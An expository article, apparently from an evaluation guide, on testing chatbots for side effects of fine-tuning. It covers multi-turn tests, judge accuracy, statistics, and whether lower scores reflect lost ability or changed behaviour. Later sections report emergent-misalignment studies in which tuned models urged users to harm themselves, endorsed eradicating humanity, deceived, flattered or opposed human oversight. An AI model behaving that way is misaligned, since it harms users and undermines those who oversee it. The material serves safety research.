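Most side-effect tests send a chatbot one message and score one reply. These tests need few resources and are easy to repeat because the original and tuned models receive the same text. But people usually talk to chatbots over several turns, and a tuned model that answers single messages well might still contradict itself, stop following an instruction or gradually change its style after a few exchanges.

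Single-turn tests cover part of what happens in conversation. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) found that 36.4 percent of user messages in real conversations made sense without anything that came before. The rest depended on earlier turns, and some errors appear only in those messages. In one example, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a data-analysis method, and later asked the model to switch to another method, t-SNE. The model kept a UMAP setting, which caused a bug. Without its earlier reply in the context, it wrote correct code, so a single-turn test would have missed the problem.

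### Scripted and simulated users

A scripted user sends the same messages whatever the chatbot says, as in MT-Bench's two-turn format, so the original and fine-tuned models face the same requests. But if the fine-tuned model asks a clarifying question, the next message won't answer it, and a judge may mark the model down for sensible behaviour. A script also can't test how a model responds when a user corrects or disputes what it has just said.

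A simulated user is a language model that plays the user and is given a goal to pursue or facts to reveal. It can answer questions and object to mistakes but, like Petri's auditor, it doesn't send both chatbots the same messages. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tests chatbots that look up documents, a simulated user worded one clue in 11 ways across 15 conversations.

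### Who writes the earlier replies

The tester can have a reference model write the earlier replies, then ask the original and tuned models only for the next one. Because both models get the same history, any difference comes from that one reply. But neither model has to continue from its own earlier mistakes. If fine-tuning makes a chatbot state more false facts in its first reply and then build on them, a test whose shared history contains no errors won't detect this.

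Earlier replies in a conversation can cause errors in later ones. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 729 replies in 150 real conversations, keeping the earlier replies from the original logs. A judge model found that 104 of the new replies (14.3 percent) wrongly carried something over from an earlier reply. Most often, GPT-5.2 stuck to an old task or assumption after the user had changed the instructions. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all the errors they retested disappeared. This suggests that the content of the earlier replies caused the errors, not the length of the conversation, although a model can't repeat a false fact that has been removed.

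Giving both models the same conversation history can show whether they repeat mistakes in that history. If each model instead continues from its own replies, the test also measures how often it makes the first mistake, but a bad later reply is harder to explain. When both tests are run and the tuned model does worse than the original only with its own history, the problem probably starts in its earlier replies.

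### What to score, and for how many turns

Scoring each reply shows where a conversation goes wrong, but the judge has to read everything before that reply to notice a contradiction. A single score for the whole conversation can hide one harmful reply among several good ones.

A short test may end before the tuned model starts to drift. In a longer test, the requests often get harder too, which makes the effect of length difficult to measure. In *ConsistentChat*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025) used a test that adds a new instruction to the same task in each of six turns, then starts another task in the seventh. The average score of one chatbot, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, fell from 8.75 on the first turn to 6.08 on the sixth. It rose to 8.40 on the seventh, with the earlier conversation still in context, then fell to 6.06 by the twelfth. Most of the decline therefore came from the accumulating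 instructions. To isolate the effect of length, a tester has to keep the difficulty of the requests constant.

### The lost-in-conversation study

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models the same tasks both in one message and split across several. One task asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the multi-turn version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then reveals one fact per message. GPT-4o-mini played the user, choosing each fact and rewording it to fit the conversation. If a model answers before the user mentions the melting, it will probably give 3 hours instead of the correct 5.

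The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, math and database queries, and ran every task ten times in each setting. Performance fell by an average of 39 percent in relative terms, according to the conference version of the paper (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4.1's score, for example, fell from 91.7 to 70.7 on math and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. The rewording explains little of this drop, because models that received all the pieces in one message did 95.1 percent as well as they did with the original wording.

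Laban and colleagues also measured how scores varied across the ten runs of each task, taking the 90th percentile as the model's best case and the 10th percentile as its worst. Averaged over the models, the best case fell from about 76 to 65 points, or 15 percent, while the gap between best and worst grew from about 24 to 50 points, or 112 percent. They concluded that the models had mainly become less reliable and had lost only a little ability.

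That split depends partly on the definitions. Four of the six kinds of task are pass-or-fail. If a model solves such a task in all ten single-turn runs but in only six of ten conversations, its best case stays at 100 and the gap rises from 0 to 100, so the entire loss counts as unreliability. The result does show that the models could often still solve a task in conversation, and that one run per task is a poor measure of how well they do. Even at temperature 0, the gap was still about 30 points.

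The fall appeared even in two-turn conversations, although the researchers checked this with just two models and 31 unusually complex tasks. They think the study probably understates the problem in real use, because their simulated user always supplied every fact and never gave up, and a model got credit for its best answer even if it came after several wrong ones. But the study may also overstate the problem, because each new message changed the task, whereas more than a third of the messages that Huang and colleagues examined stood alone. The tasks also had checkable solutions, so the results may not apply to creative writing or personal advice.

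Newer models also do worse in longer conversations. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 in conversations where users also revise earlier details or ask for something else. Accuracy fell by up to roughly 30 percent from the single-turn level. On software tasks, some models, including GPT-5.1, did much worse because they reached the limit of 100 tool calls. The 30 percent drop is smaller than the one Laban and colleagues found, but the tasks were different, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models have improved.

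### TurnWise

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tests open-ended requests in conversations of up to eight turns, built around instructions from AlpacaEval. In one, the user asks about memorable game-winning plays in sport, then asks the model to describe a winning play as a commentator would. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the earlier replies for every model tested. The last request always makes sense on its own, so the researchers could also send it as a single message.

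GPT-4.1 then compared each model's reply in the conversation with the same model's reply to the single message. A win rate below 50 percent means that the model did worse in conversation. The researchers also compared both replies with GPT-4 Turbo's reply to the single message. Some of the win rates were:

| Model | In conversation, against its own single-turn reply | Single message, against GPT-4 Turbo | In conversation, against GPT-4 Turbo |
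|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2% | 88.5% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% | 83.5% | 82.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2% | 49.7% | 48.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% | 16.3% | 18.7% |

Both comparisons show GPT-5 Chat doing worse in conversation, but their results differ for Llama 3.1 8B. Reply length may be one reason, because Graf and colleagues corrected for it only in the comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. If Llama writes shorter replies in conversation and the judge favors longer ones, that would lower only the uncorrected figure.

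To test whether the shared history mattered, they replaced GPT-4 Turbo's earlier replies with ones from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and retested six versions of another model, Olmo 3 7B. No win rate changed by more than 2 points. But the last request never depends on the earlier replies, so weaker replies were unlikely to make the final answer much worse.

### How well judges grade whole conversations

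*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu et al., 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of conversations about research papers and company reports. One conversation in each pair had a single planted flaw. GPT-5.5 wrote the two conversations separately so that judges couldn't find the flaw by comparing an original with an altered copy. It also checked that the flaw appeared only in the intended turn and that the source document supported every other claim. Of 1,200 pairs, 652 remained after these checks and later filtering.

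A judge got credit only if it identified the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and which of seven kinds of flaw it was. The researchers rated judges and pairs on one scale with a Bradley–Terry model, as Arena-Hard does for chatbots. For a pair of median difficulty, the ratings imply that judges would fully identify a flaw this often:

| Judge | No request for clarification | Disorganised answer | Invented answer |
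|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 94% | over 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 55% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 32% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1% | 2% | 38% |

The hardest flaw for judges to identify was answering an ambiguous question without asking what the user meant, so many judges may miss the change if fine-tuning makes a chatbot ask fewer clarifying questions. However, the percentages are lower than the share of correct verdicts, because a judge that picks the better conversation for the wrong reason gets no credit.

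Judges also did better on conversations they had written. GPT-5.5 ranked second on its own conversations but fell to seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them, while Opus rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges barely changed. A tester should therefore avoid using the same model to write a shared conversation history and to judge the replies.

When Tang and colleagues had the judges grade each conversation separately from 1 to 10, the judges ranked similarly to how they had when comparing conversations, with a Spearman correlation of 0.81. A judge that compares conversations well may therefore not be the best choice for grading them one at a time. *RankJudge* also doesn't show whether judges notice gradual changes, because the flaws it tests each occur in one turn, whereas fine-tuning might make every reply slightly vaguer.

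### Before and after fine-tuning

Few studies have measured the same model before and after fine-tuning in both single-turn and longer conversations. Three recent ones did, but they all trained models to be better at conversation, so they don't show what happens in longer conversations after training for something else, such as a friendlier tone. Ackerman and Panickssery's MT-Bench comparison covers two turns, but its result is too uncertain to settle the question.

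Graf and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 multi-turn conversations. As a control, they cut the same conversations down to one turn. The first two columns show win rates against GPT-4 Turbo:

| Version of the model | Single message | In conversation | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 23.9% | 10.0% | 66.7% |
| Tuned on full conversations | 25.6% | 20.7% | 63.2% |
| Tuned on one-turn versions | 25.5% | 16.9% | 59.7% |

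Single-message tests would have shown almost no change, although the win rate in conversation had doubled. The one-turn versions produced 6.9 of the 10.7 points gained, so much of the improvement came from more chat data of any kind. As side effects, the model's MMLU score fell, and its score for following checkable instructions fell from 81.3 to 72.8 percent with the full conversations.

When the researchers added single-turn conversations to preference tuning, the single-message win rate rose from 42.8 to 50.1 percent, but the win rate in conversation only from 37.4 to 38.6 percent. They don't report repeated training runs, so some of these differences could be due to the training seed.

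*Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait to answer until the user had supplied all the facts. On the tasks from the lost-in-conversation study, Llama-3.1-8B's multi-turn accuracy rose from 44.7 to 71.7 percent. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, became less accurate when it received the whole task in one message, a side effect that multi-turn tests alone would have missed.

The third study's results give more support to single-turn tests. Chen and colleagues tuned three models on each of five sets of conversations, and the single-turn and multi-turn scores moved in the same direction in 14 of the 15 cases. The exception was Mistral-7B tuned on conversations from a public chatbot website, whose single-turn score rose from 4.41 to 5.48 while its multi-turn score fell from 5.71 to 5.06. But all three were base models, not yet trained to act as assistants, so most training on conversations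 would improve both scores. Single-turn results may be a poorer guide to the smaller changes from tuning a finished chatbot.

### A test with 100 conversations

Suppose a company wants to know whether making its chatbot friendlier has made it worse in conversation. It writes 100 scenarios, modelled on real conversations, with five user messages each. The original and tuned models each go through all 100, with their own earlier replies kept in the conversation. A judge who doesn't know which model took part reads the conversation so far and grades each reply from 1 to 10. Subtracting the original model's grade from the tuned model's on each turn gives 500 differences.

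The 500 results are not independent, because if the tuned model misunderstands the user in the first turn, its next four replies will probably be worse as well. Huang and colleagues found errors clustered in this way. Errors affected 14.3 percent of replies, and conversations had about five replies each. If the errors were independent, they would have appeared in about 53 percent of conversations, but they appeared in 39 percent. Differences in conversation length probably explain only part of the gap.

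The company should therefore average the five differences within each conversation and calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. If n is the number of conversations, m the number of turns in each, σ² the variance of the differences on single turns and ρ the correlation between the differences on two turns of the same conversation, the standard error is:

SE = √(σ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (n × m))

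With a variance of 4 and a ρ of 0.4, the standard error is 0.14 and the smallest detectable change is 0.40 points. If the company treated the turns as independent, it would calculate a standard error of 0.09 and a smallest detectable change of 0.25 points. When nothing had changed, it would then report a significant change about 22 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The company doesn't need to know ρ, because the spread of the 100 conversation averages already reflects it.

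Adding conversations lowers the smallest detectable change more than adding turns does. Doubling the number of conversations to 200 lowers it to 0.29 points, whereas doubling the turns per conversation to ten requires about the same number of judgments but lowers it only to 0.38.

The average over all five turns can also hide a problem that starts late. If the tuned model's grades fall by 0.5 points in only the last two turns, the overall average falls by 0.2, and the test has less than a 30 percent chance of finding a significant difference. A test of only the last two turns would have about an 85 percent chance, but the company has to choose those turns before it sees the results.

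A fall in conversation may simply reflect a general loss of quality. To check, the company can rewrite the last request of each scenario as a single message that includes all the necessary details, and give it to both models. Suppose the results for the last request are:

| | Single message | In conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Tuned model | 7.9 | 6.9 |

The tuned model scores 0.5 points lower than the original in conversation and 0.1 points lower on single messages, so the loss specific to conversation is 0.4 points. The tuned model's score falls by 1.0 point from single messages to conversation, but the original model's score also falls by 0.6.

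If the company runs each scenario several times, all the runs of a scenario count as one result, like repeated answers to one prompt. *Found in Conversation* ran about 1,000 conversations for each model and setting, ten for each of about 100 tasks. With so few different tasks, the 95 percent interval for Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy before training was 38.3 to 51.4 percent, about twice as wide as it would have been with 1,000 independent conversations.

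## Telling lost ability from changed behaviour

A tuned model that scores lower than the original may have lost an ability, or it may still have the ability and use it less. A new prompt or a little more training will often reverse a change in behaviour, but the developer has to teach a lost ability again. Users may not notice the difference, because both give them worse answers.

### The dispute over ChatGPT

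In July 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. They asked both versions whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent. On 50 programming problems, the share of answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52 to 10 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, that the default behaviour had changed but the tests did not show a loss of ability. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 percent. When they added composite numbers, they found that the March version labelled almost every number prime and the June version labelled almost every number composite, so on their account neither version could distinguish primes from composites.

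Youden's J separates the ability to tell primes from composites from the tendency to say "prime". Suppose the March version says "prime" for 98 percent of primes and 97 percent of composites. Its sensitivity is 0.98 and its specificity is 0.03, so J, their sum minus 1, is 0.01. If the June version says "prime" for 2 percent of primes and 1 percent of composites, its J is also 0.01. Accuracy on primes has fallen by 96 percentage points, but the March version already had almost no ability to tell them from composites.

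The fall in the coding score came from formatting. The June version wrapped its code in marks that tell a chat window to display the text as code. A Python interpreter doesn't recognise these marks, so the programs failed to run. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the extra text in a later version of their paper, the June score rose to 70 percent, above the March score.

The later version of the paper also used equal numbers of primes and composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84 percent for the March version to 51 percent for the June version. The March score is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's account of that version, because a model that called every number prime would have scored 50 percent. Chen, Zaharia and Zou partly attribute the fall to the June version's failure to work step by step when the prompt told it to. If so, the June version may have been able to do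 the calculation but skipped it. A tester could check by getting it to write out the steps and seeing whether its accuracy recovered.

### Trying to restore the skill

The easiest test is to improve the prompt, for example by asking the model to show its working or by specifying the format of the answer. The tester should try the same prompts on both models, choose the best one for each model on a practice set, and report the scores on new items. Trying more prompts on one model would give it an unfair advantage.

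Putting worked examples in the prompt is a stronger test than rewording it, as Chinchilla's answers to the BBQ questions showed. A tester who had tried only a few rewordings might have concluded that the model could not answer them.

If prompts fail, the tester can briefly retrain the tuned model on the old task, using different items from those in the test so that the model doesn't just learn the answers. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a clean version of this test. The researchers taught a model facts about invented people, then trained it on a second group of people. Its accuracy on the first group collapsed early in the new training. When they retrained it on half of the first group, most of its accuracy on the other half returned. The model could not have worked out facts about one invented person from facts about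 another, so it must have kept the facts it seemed to have forgotten. The paper calls this "spurious forgetting" and attributes it to a disruption in how the model applies its knowledge to a task.

With a skill such as arithmetic, the result is harder to interpret, because practice on some problems also helps with others. Suppose the original model solves 80 percent of problems, the tuned model solves 50 percent, and retraining on 50 examples raises the tuned model to 74 percent. The retraining has recovered 24 of the 30 lost points. The tester can estimate how much of this is new learning by giving the same 50 examples to a similar model that never had the skill. If that model improves from 20 to 24 percent, new learning accounts for about 4 points, and the other 20 probably come from ability that the tuned model had kept. The tester should also give the examples to the original model. If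 it rises to 83 percent, the tuned model is still 9 points behind.

A tester who fails to restore the skill can't conclude that it is gone, because different prompts, more examples or a higher learning rate might have worked. A successful recovery is more informative, but the side effect is still harmful because users who type an ordinary request will get the worse answer.

### Emergent misalignment

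The same problem arises with harmful behaviour. Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and found that it gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. These answers included instructions for users to electrocute themselves, suggestions to make quick money through violence, and calls to eradicate humanity. Researchers have since produced this *emergent misalignment* by tuning models on wrong advice about many subjects and on some data that looks harmless.

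A loss of ability can look like misalignment. When a model gives a false answer, the cause may be dishonesty or lost knowledge. Domingues and colleagues built a test called EMERGE to distinguish the two. They count a change as emergent misalignment only if the prompts and the harmful content are both outside the training subject, and the change is in behaviour rather than capability.

EMERGE has about 400 test items for each of eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to human oversight, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. The thirteen training datasets include insecure code, wrong advice on cars, careers and finance, and wrong answers in medicine and mathematics. Where a dataset had subtle and blatant versions, the researchers used the blatant one.

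Two judge models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1-mini, give each answer separate scores from 0 to 100 for behaviour and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its coherence score is above 50 and its behaviour score is below 30. If the user asks for something dangerous, a refusal counts as a good answer. But in tests of hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination, scoring requires an answer to compare with a reference, so the researchers exclude refusals.

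They also measured capability with three tests that need no judge: 500 science questions from ARC-Challenge, 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 instructions from IFEval. The table shows the average changes across the thirteen datasets. The misalignment shift is the headroom-adjusted Δ, where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The other columns are in percentage points.

| Model | Misalignment shift | Capability | Coherent answers | Refusals |
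|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B lost more than 5 points of capability, the level at which Domingues and colleagues flag a result as possibly confounded. Ministral also had the largest misalignment shift, so part of that shift may come from lost ability. But the two Gemma 3 models had almost the same misalignment shift, although the smaller one lost 5.9 points of capability and the larger one gained 1.3. A general loss of ability is therefore unlikely to explain most of the misalignment. A reduced tendency to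 refuse is also unlikely to explain most of it, because both Gemma 3 models refused slightly more often after tuning.

The matched controls support this reading. On the four behaviours that the judges compare with a reference, the average shift was 0.261 with the misaligned datasets and −0.023 with the controls. Capability fell by only 1.4 points with the misaligned datasets and rose by 0.1 with the controls. The researchers argue that this small difference in capability cannot explain the large difference in behaviour.

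They also checked whether the models that lost more capability behaved worse. The correlations were weak, the strongest being −0.27 for hallucination. These results don't rule out a link, because noise in the capability scores can hide a real correlation. If tuning changes the result on 10 percent of 200 items, the standard error of the difference is √(0.10 / 200), or 2.2 percentage points. School science and arithmetic are also poor proxies for the knowledge a model needs to avoid false claims on other subjects.

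Tuning Ministral on secure code, one of the controls, produced an unexpectedly large misalignment shift of 0.275. No other control produced a shift above 0.090. Secure code is also the only control whose prompts differ from those of the dataset it accompanies. Some of Ministral's shift after training on insecure code may therefore come from training on code of any kind.

### When a capability test measures behaviour

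The capability tests may also pick up misalignment. Training on wrong solutions to mathematical problems lowered the models' GSM8K scores by an average of 22.6 points. Domingues and colleagues leave this result out of their comparison because the test covers the same subject as the training. The drop doesn't show whether the models lost ability or changed their behaviour, since a model that has learned to give wrong solutions may still be able to find the right ones.

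Training on wrong legal advice lowered the average score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, by 10.6 points. The models may have lost some knowledge of science, or they may have picked up a general habit of choosing wrong answers. In the second case, the lower score would be a symptom of misalignment, not a rival explanation for it. The capability tests included no worked examples in the prompt. Adding some correctly solved questions, or retraining briefly on correct answers from another subject, could help distinguish lost knowledge from a habit of answering wrongly.

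### Models that barely learned the training task

Two of the thirteen datasets train models in behaviours that EMERGE measures, hallucination and sycophancy. Domingues and colleagues used these to check whether each model had learned the intended behaviour. On the hallucination dataset, Ministral's shift in hallucination was 0.995, close to the maximum, and Llama-3.3-70B's was 0.974. Gemma-4-31B's was 0.010 and Qwen3.8-27B's was zero. These last two models also learned little sycophancy from the other dataset.

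The two models with the lowest misalignment shifts may therefore look robust partly because the training had little effect on them. This check is rough, since only 23 hallucination questions and 71 sycophancy questions fell outside the subjects of the training data. And the training did change Gemma-4-31B, whose shift in deception was 0.425. Still, anyone who reports that fine-tuning had no side effects should first show that the model learned the intended task.

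### Coherence as a confounder

A capability test can't replace a measure of coherence. Qwen3-8B's coherence fell more than any other model's, while its capability score rose slightly. The tuned model could still pick the right answers to science questions and solve arithmetic problems, but it wrote confused replies to open-ended prompts much more often.

The researchers leave incoherent answers out of the misalignment rate, so a large fall in coherence makes the rate uncertain. If a tuned model gives 100 answers, and 75 are coherent and 15 of those are misaligned, the reported rate is 20 percent. The rate among all 100 answers is 15 percent if none of the 25 incoherent ones expresses anything harmful, and 40 percent if all of them would have been harmful had the model written them clearly.

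Domingues and colleagues recalculated their results using only the items they could score for both models, and the shifts kept the same order. This makes it unlikely that the original and tuned models got different scores because they answered different questions. The recalculation can't show what the incoherent answers would have been like had they been coherent.

Judges can also be wrong about coherence. In one test of sycophancy, the user's last message only asks whether the model is sure. A judge that did not see the earlier conversation sometimes marked short but reasonable replies as incoherent, and its scores improved after the researchers added that context. A tester should read some of the answers that a judge rejects, especially if tuning has made the model's replies shorter.

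### Eight questions that miss changes

Most studies of emergent misalignment use the eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues' original work and report the share of harmful answers. Domingues and colleagues put these questions to all 104 of their tuned models. The share of harmful answers correlated at 0.84 with the average shift across the eight behaviours, so it was a reasonable guide to the overall size of the change.

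But a developer who used only the eight questions would have found nothing wrong with the insecure code or wrong mathematics datasets. Models tuned on either dataset scored zero on these questions, averaged over the eight models, but those tuned on insecure code had a shift of 0.18 in discrimination, and those tuned on wrong mathematics had a shift of 0.31 in deception.

Two models with the same rate could also have different problems. Among 1,317 pairs of tuned models with identical rates, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The median pair's largest difference was 0.28, whereas random variation in the choice of test items would explain only about 0.07. Most of the large differences were in deception.

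The two behaviours that the eight questions missed can also be interpreted in other ways. The discrimination items describe two people and ask which of them did something, but they don't include enough information to tell, so the only correct answer is that nobody can know. The judges are instructed to count an unsupported choice of either group as stereotyping. A model that has only started guessing more often would therefore seem more prejudiced. A tester could check whether it chooses the stereotyped person more often than the other one.

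In the deception tests, the prompt pressures the model to deny a true statement. The judges agreed with a human reader less often on these tests than on most other behaviours. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, compared with averages of about 0.6 across all eight behaviours. These estimates are based on about 22 answers per behaviour and one human reader. Judge error alone is unlikely to explain the deception results, because the same judges scored the matched controls and found a slight fall in deception.

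The study's main statistical limitation is that it used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset. Fraser and colleagues found that the seed can change safety scores considerably. An unlucky run would distort the average over thirteen datasets less than it would a result such as Ministral's 0.275 on secure code, which comes from one training run.

### Misalignment after harmless training

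A model may give harmful answers after training on data that contains nothing harmful. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 statements of unpopular taste in art, music, colours and architecture. They collected 150 answers to each of the eight usual questions. Of the 1,200 answers, 918 were coherent, and 54 of these (5.88 percent) were misaligned. The rate was 4.52 percent after training on 200 factual answers with a theme of excrement. An earlier study reported 4.01 percent for a model tuned on deliberately misaligned code.

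This result challenges studies that attribute a rate of a few percent to the harmful content of the training data. Any unusual data might weaken a model's safety training. The result is consistent with the nearly clean controls in EMERGE, because those control models were trained on ordinary, correct answers, which probably differ much less from what the models wrote before. Unpopular tastes are also not entirely neutral, since they might teach a model to play a contrary character. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations or rule out a loss of capability.

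The 5.88 percent is also less precise than it looks, because the rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent when the researchers scored the same answers in other ways. Judges tend to give round numbers, so the rate depended heavily on whether answers scored exactly at the thresholds were counted. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this choice alone changed the rate from 3.7 to 9.6 percent. Weighting the possible scores by their probabilities, as G-Eval does, gave 5.88 percent either way. This weighting wasn't possible with GPT-5 mini, whose probabilities are not available, and the rate was 8.0 or 12.9 percent depending on the same choice.

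Gupta and colleagues do not give a rate for Llama before tuning, so the 5.88 percent doesn't show how much the training changed the model. The figure also leaves out 282 incoherent answers, nearly a quarter of the total, so the training affected more than the model's values.

### Realignment and the length of answers

Several studies have found that a small amount of good data can reverse emergent misalignment. This looks like a successful recovery test and suggests that the misalignment was a shallow change in behaviour. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) examined this in *An Emergent Mirage*, using 6,000 finance questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. They tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again.

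Training on risky answers in the first stage made the model misaligned. In the second stage, as few as 40 safe examples realigned it. It then stayed aligned in the third stage, even though it was learning from the risky answers again, as if the safe training had protected it.

The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they repeated the experiment with safe answers of similar length, the third stage made the model misaligned again. The apparent immunity had therefore come from a difference in style between the two datasets.

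The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that rapid realignment largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. The results in the body mainly show that realignment no longer lasted. They come from one model, with detailed results for only one dataset, though the paper mentions similar trends with medical advice. Still, they are enough to show that brief retraining is a weaker test than it seems if the new examples differ from the old ones in more than the behaviour under study. To test whether a friendlier chatbot has kept its willingness to correct users, for example, the developer should retrain it on corrections as long and as warm as its usual replies.

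Rao and colleagues also tested their models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and found no strong sign of misalignment. They concluded that emergent misalignment mainly affects answers to harmless questions. In EMERGE, however, models became more likely to comply with StrongREJECT requests, with an average shift of 0.23. The two studies used different models and training data, so a test result from one model may not hold for another.

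### Safety scores for incoherent answers

A safety classifier can mistake incoherent replies for harmful ones. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, and the classifier mistook the tuned model's one-character replies for harmful ones. The share of replies flagged as harmful also rose for the larger Qwen-3-8B, from 6.8 to 35.8 percent.

Training on true-or-false questions also led to incoherent replies, but it had the opposite effect on Qwen-3-4B, lowering its rate from 27.0 to 5.2 percent. A developer could conclude that short-answer training makes this model dangerous or safe, depending on the dataset. Neither rate is good evidence of how the model would respond to a dangerous request if it wrote a proper reply.

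Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity next to every safety score. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, in their case the old and small GPT-2. If the text has N tokens and p is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it, then:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

Higher perplexity suggests less natural text. If every token had a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10. For Qwen-3-4B, the average harmfulness rate rose with perplexity, which suggests the classifier may have been reacting to broken text.

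Perplexity takes little compute and needs no judge, but it misses some failures. A fluent reply about the wrong subject can have low perplexity, and so can a sentence that the model repeats over and over. EMERGE's coherence score also covers relevance to the prompt, but it relies on a judge. A tester can use both measures and read the replies that score well on one and poorly on the other.

Safety results can conflict because of differences in prompts as well as incoherence. After tuning on mathematical problems with written solutions, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a selection from BeaverTails, another set of harmful requests. Both tests used the same classifier, so the difference came from the prompts.

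Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the harmful requests as multiple-choice questions for models that now answer only in letters, to test what the tuned model would do in the format it has learned. But they cite a study in which forced-choice questions got models to comply with requests they would otherwise have refused. The original model therefore has to answer the multiple-choice versions too, or the tester may mistake an effect of the format for an effect of the training.
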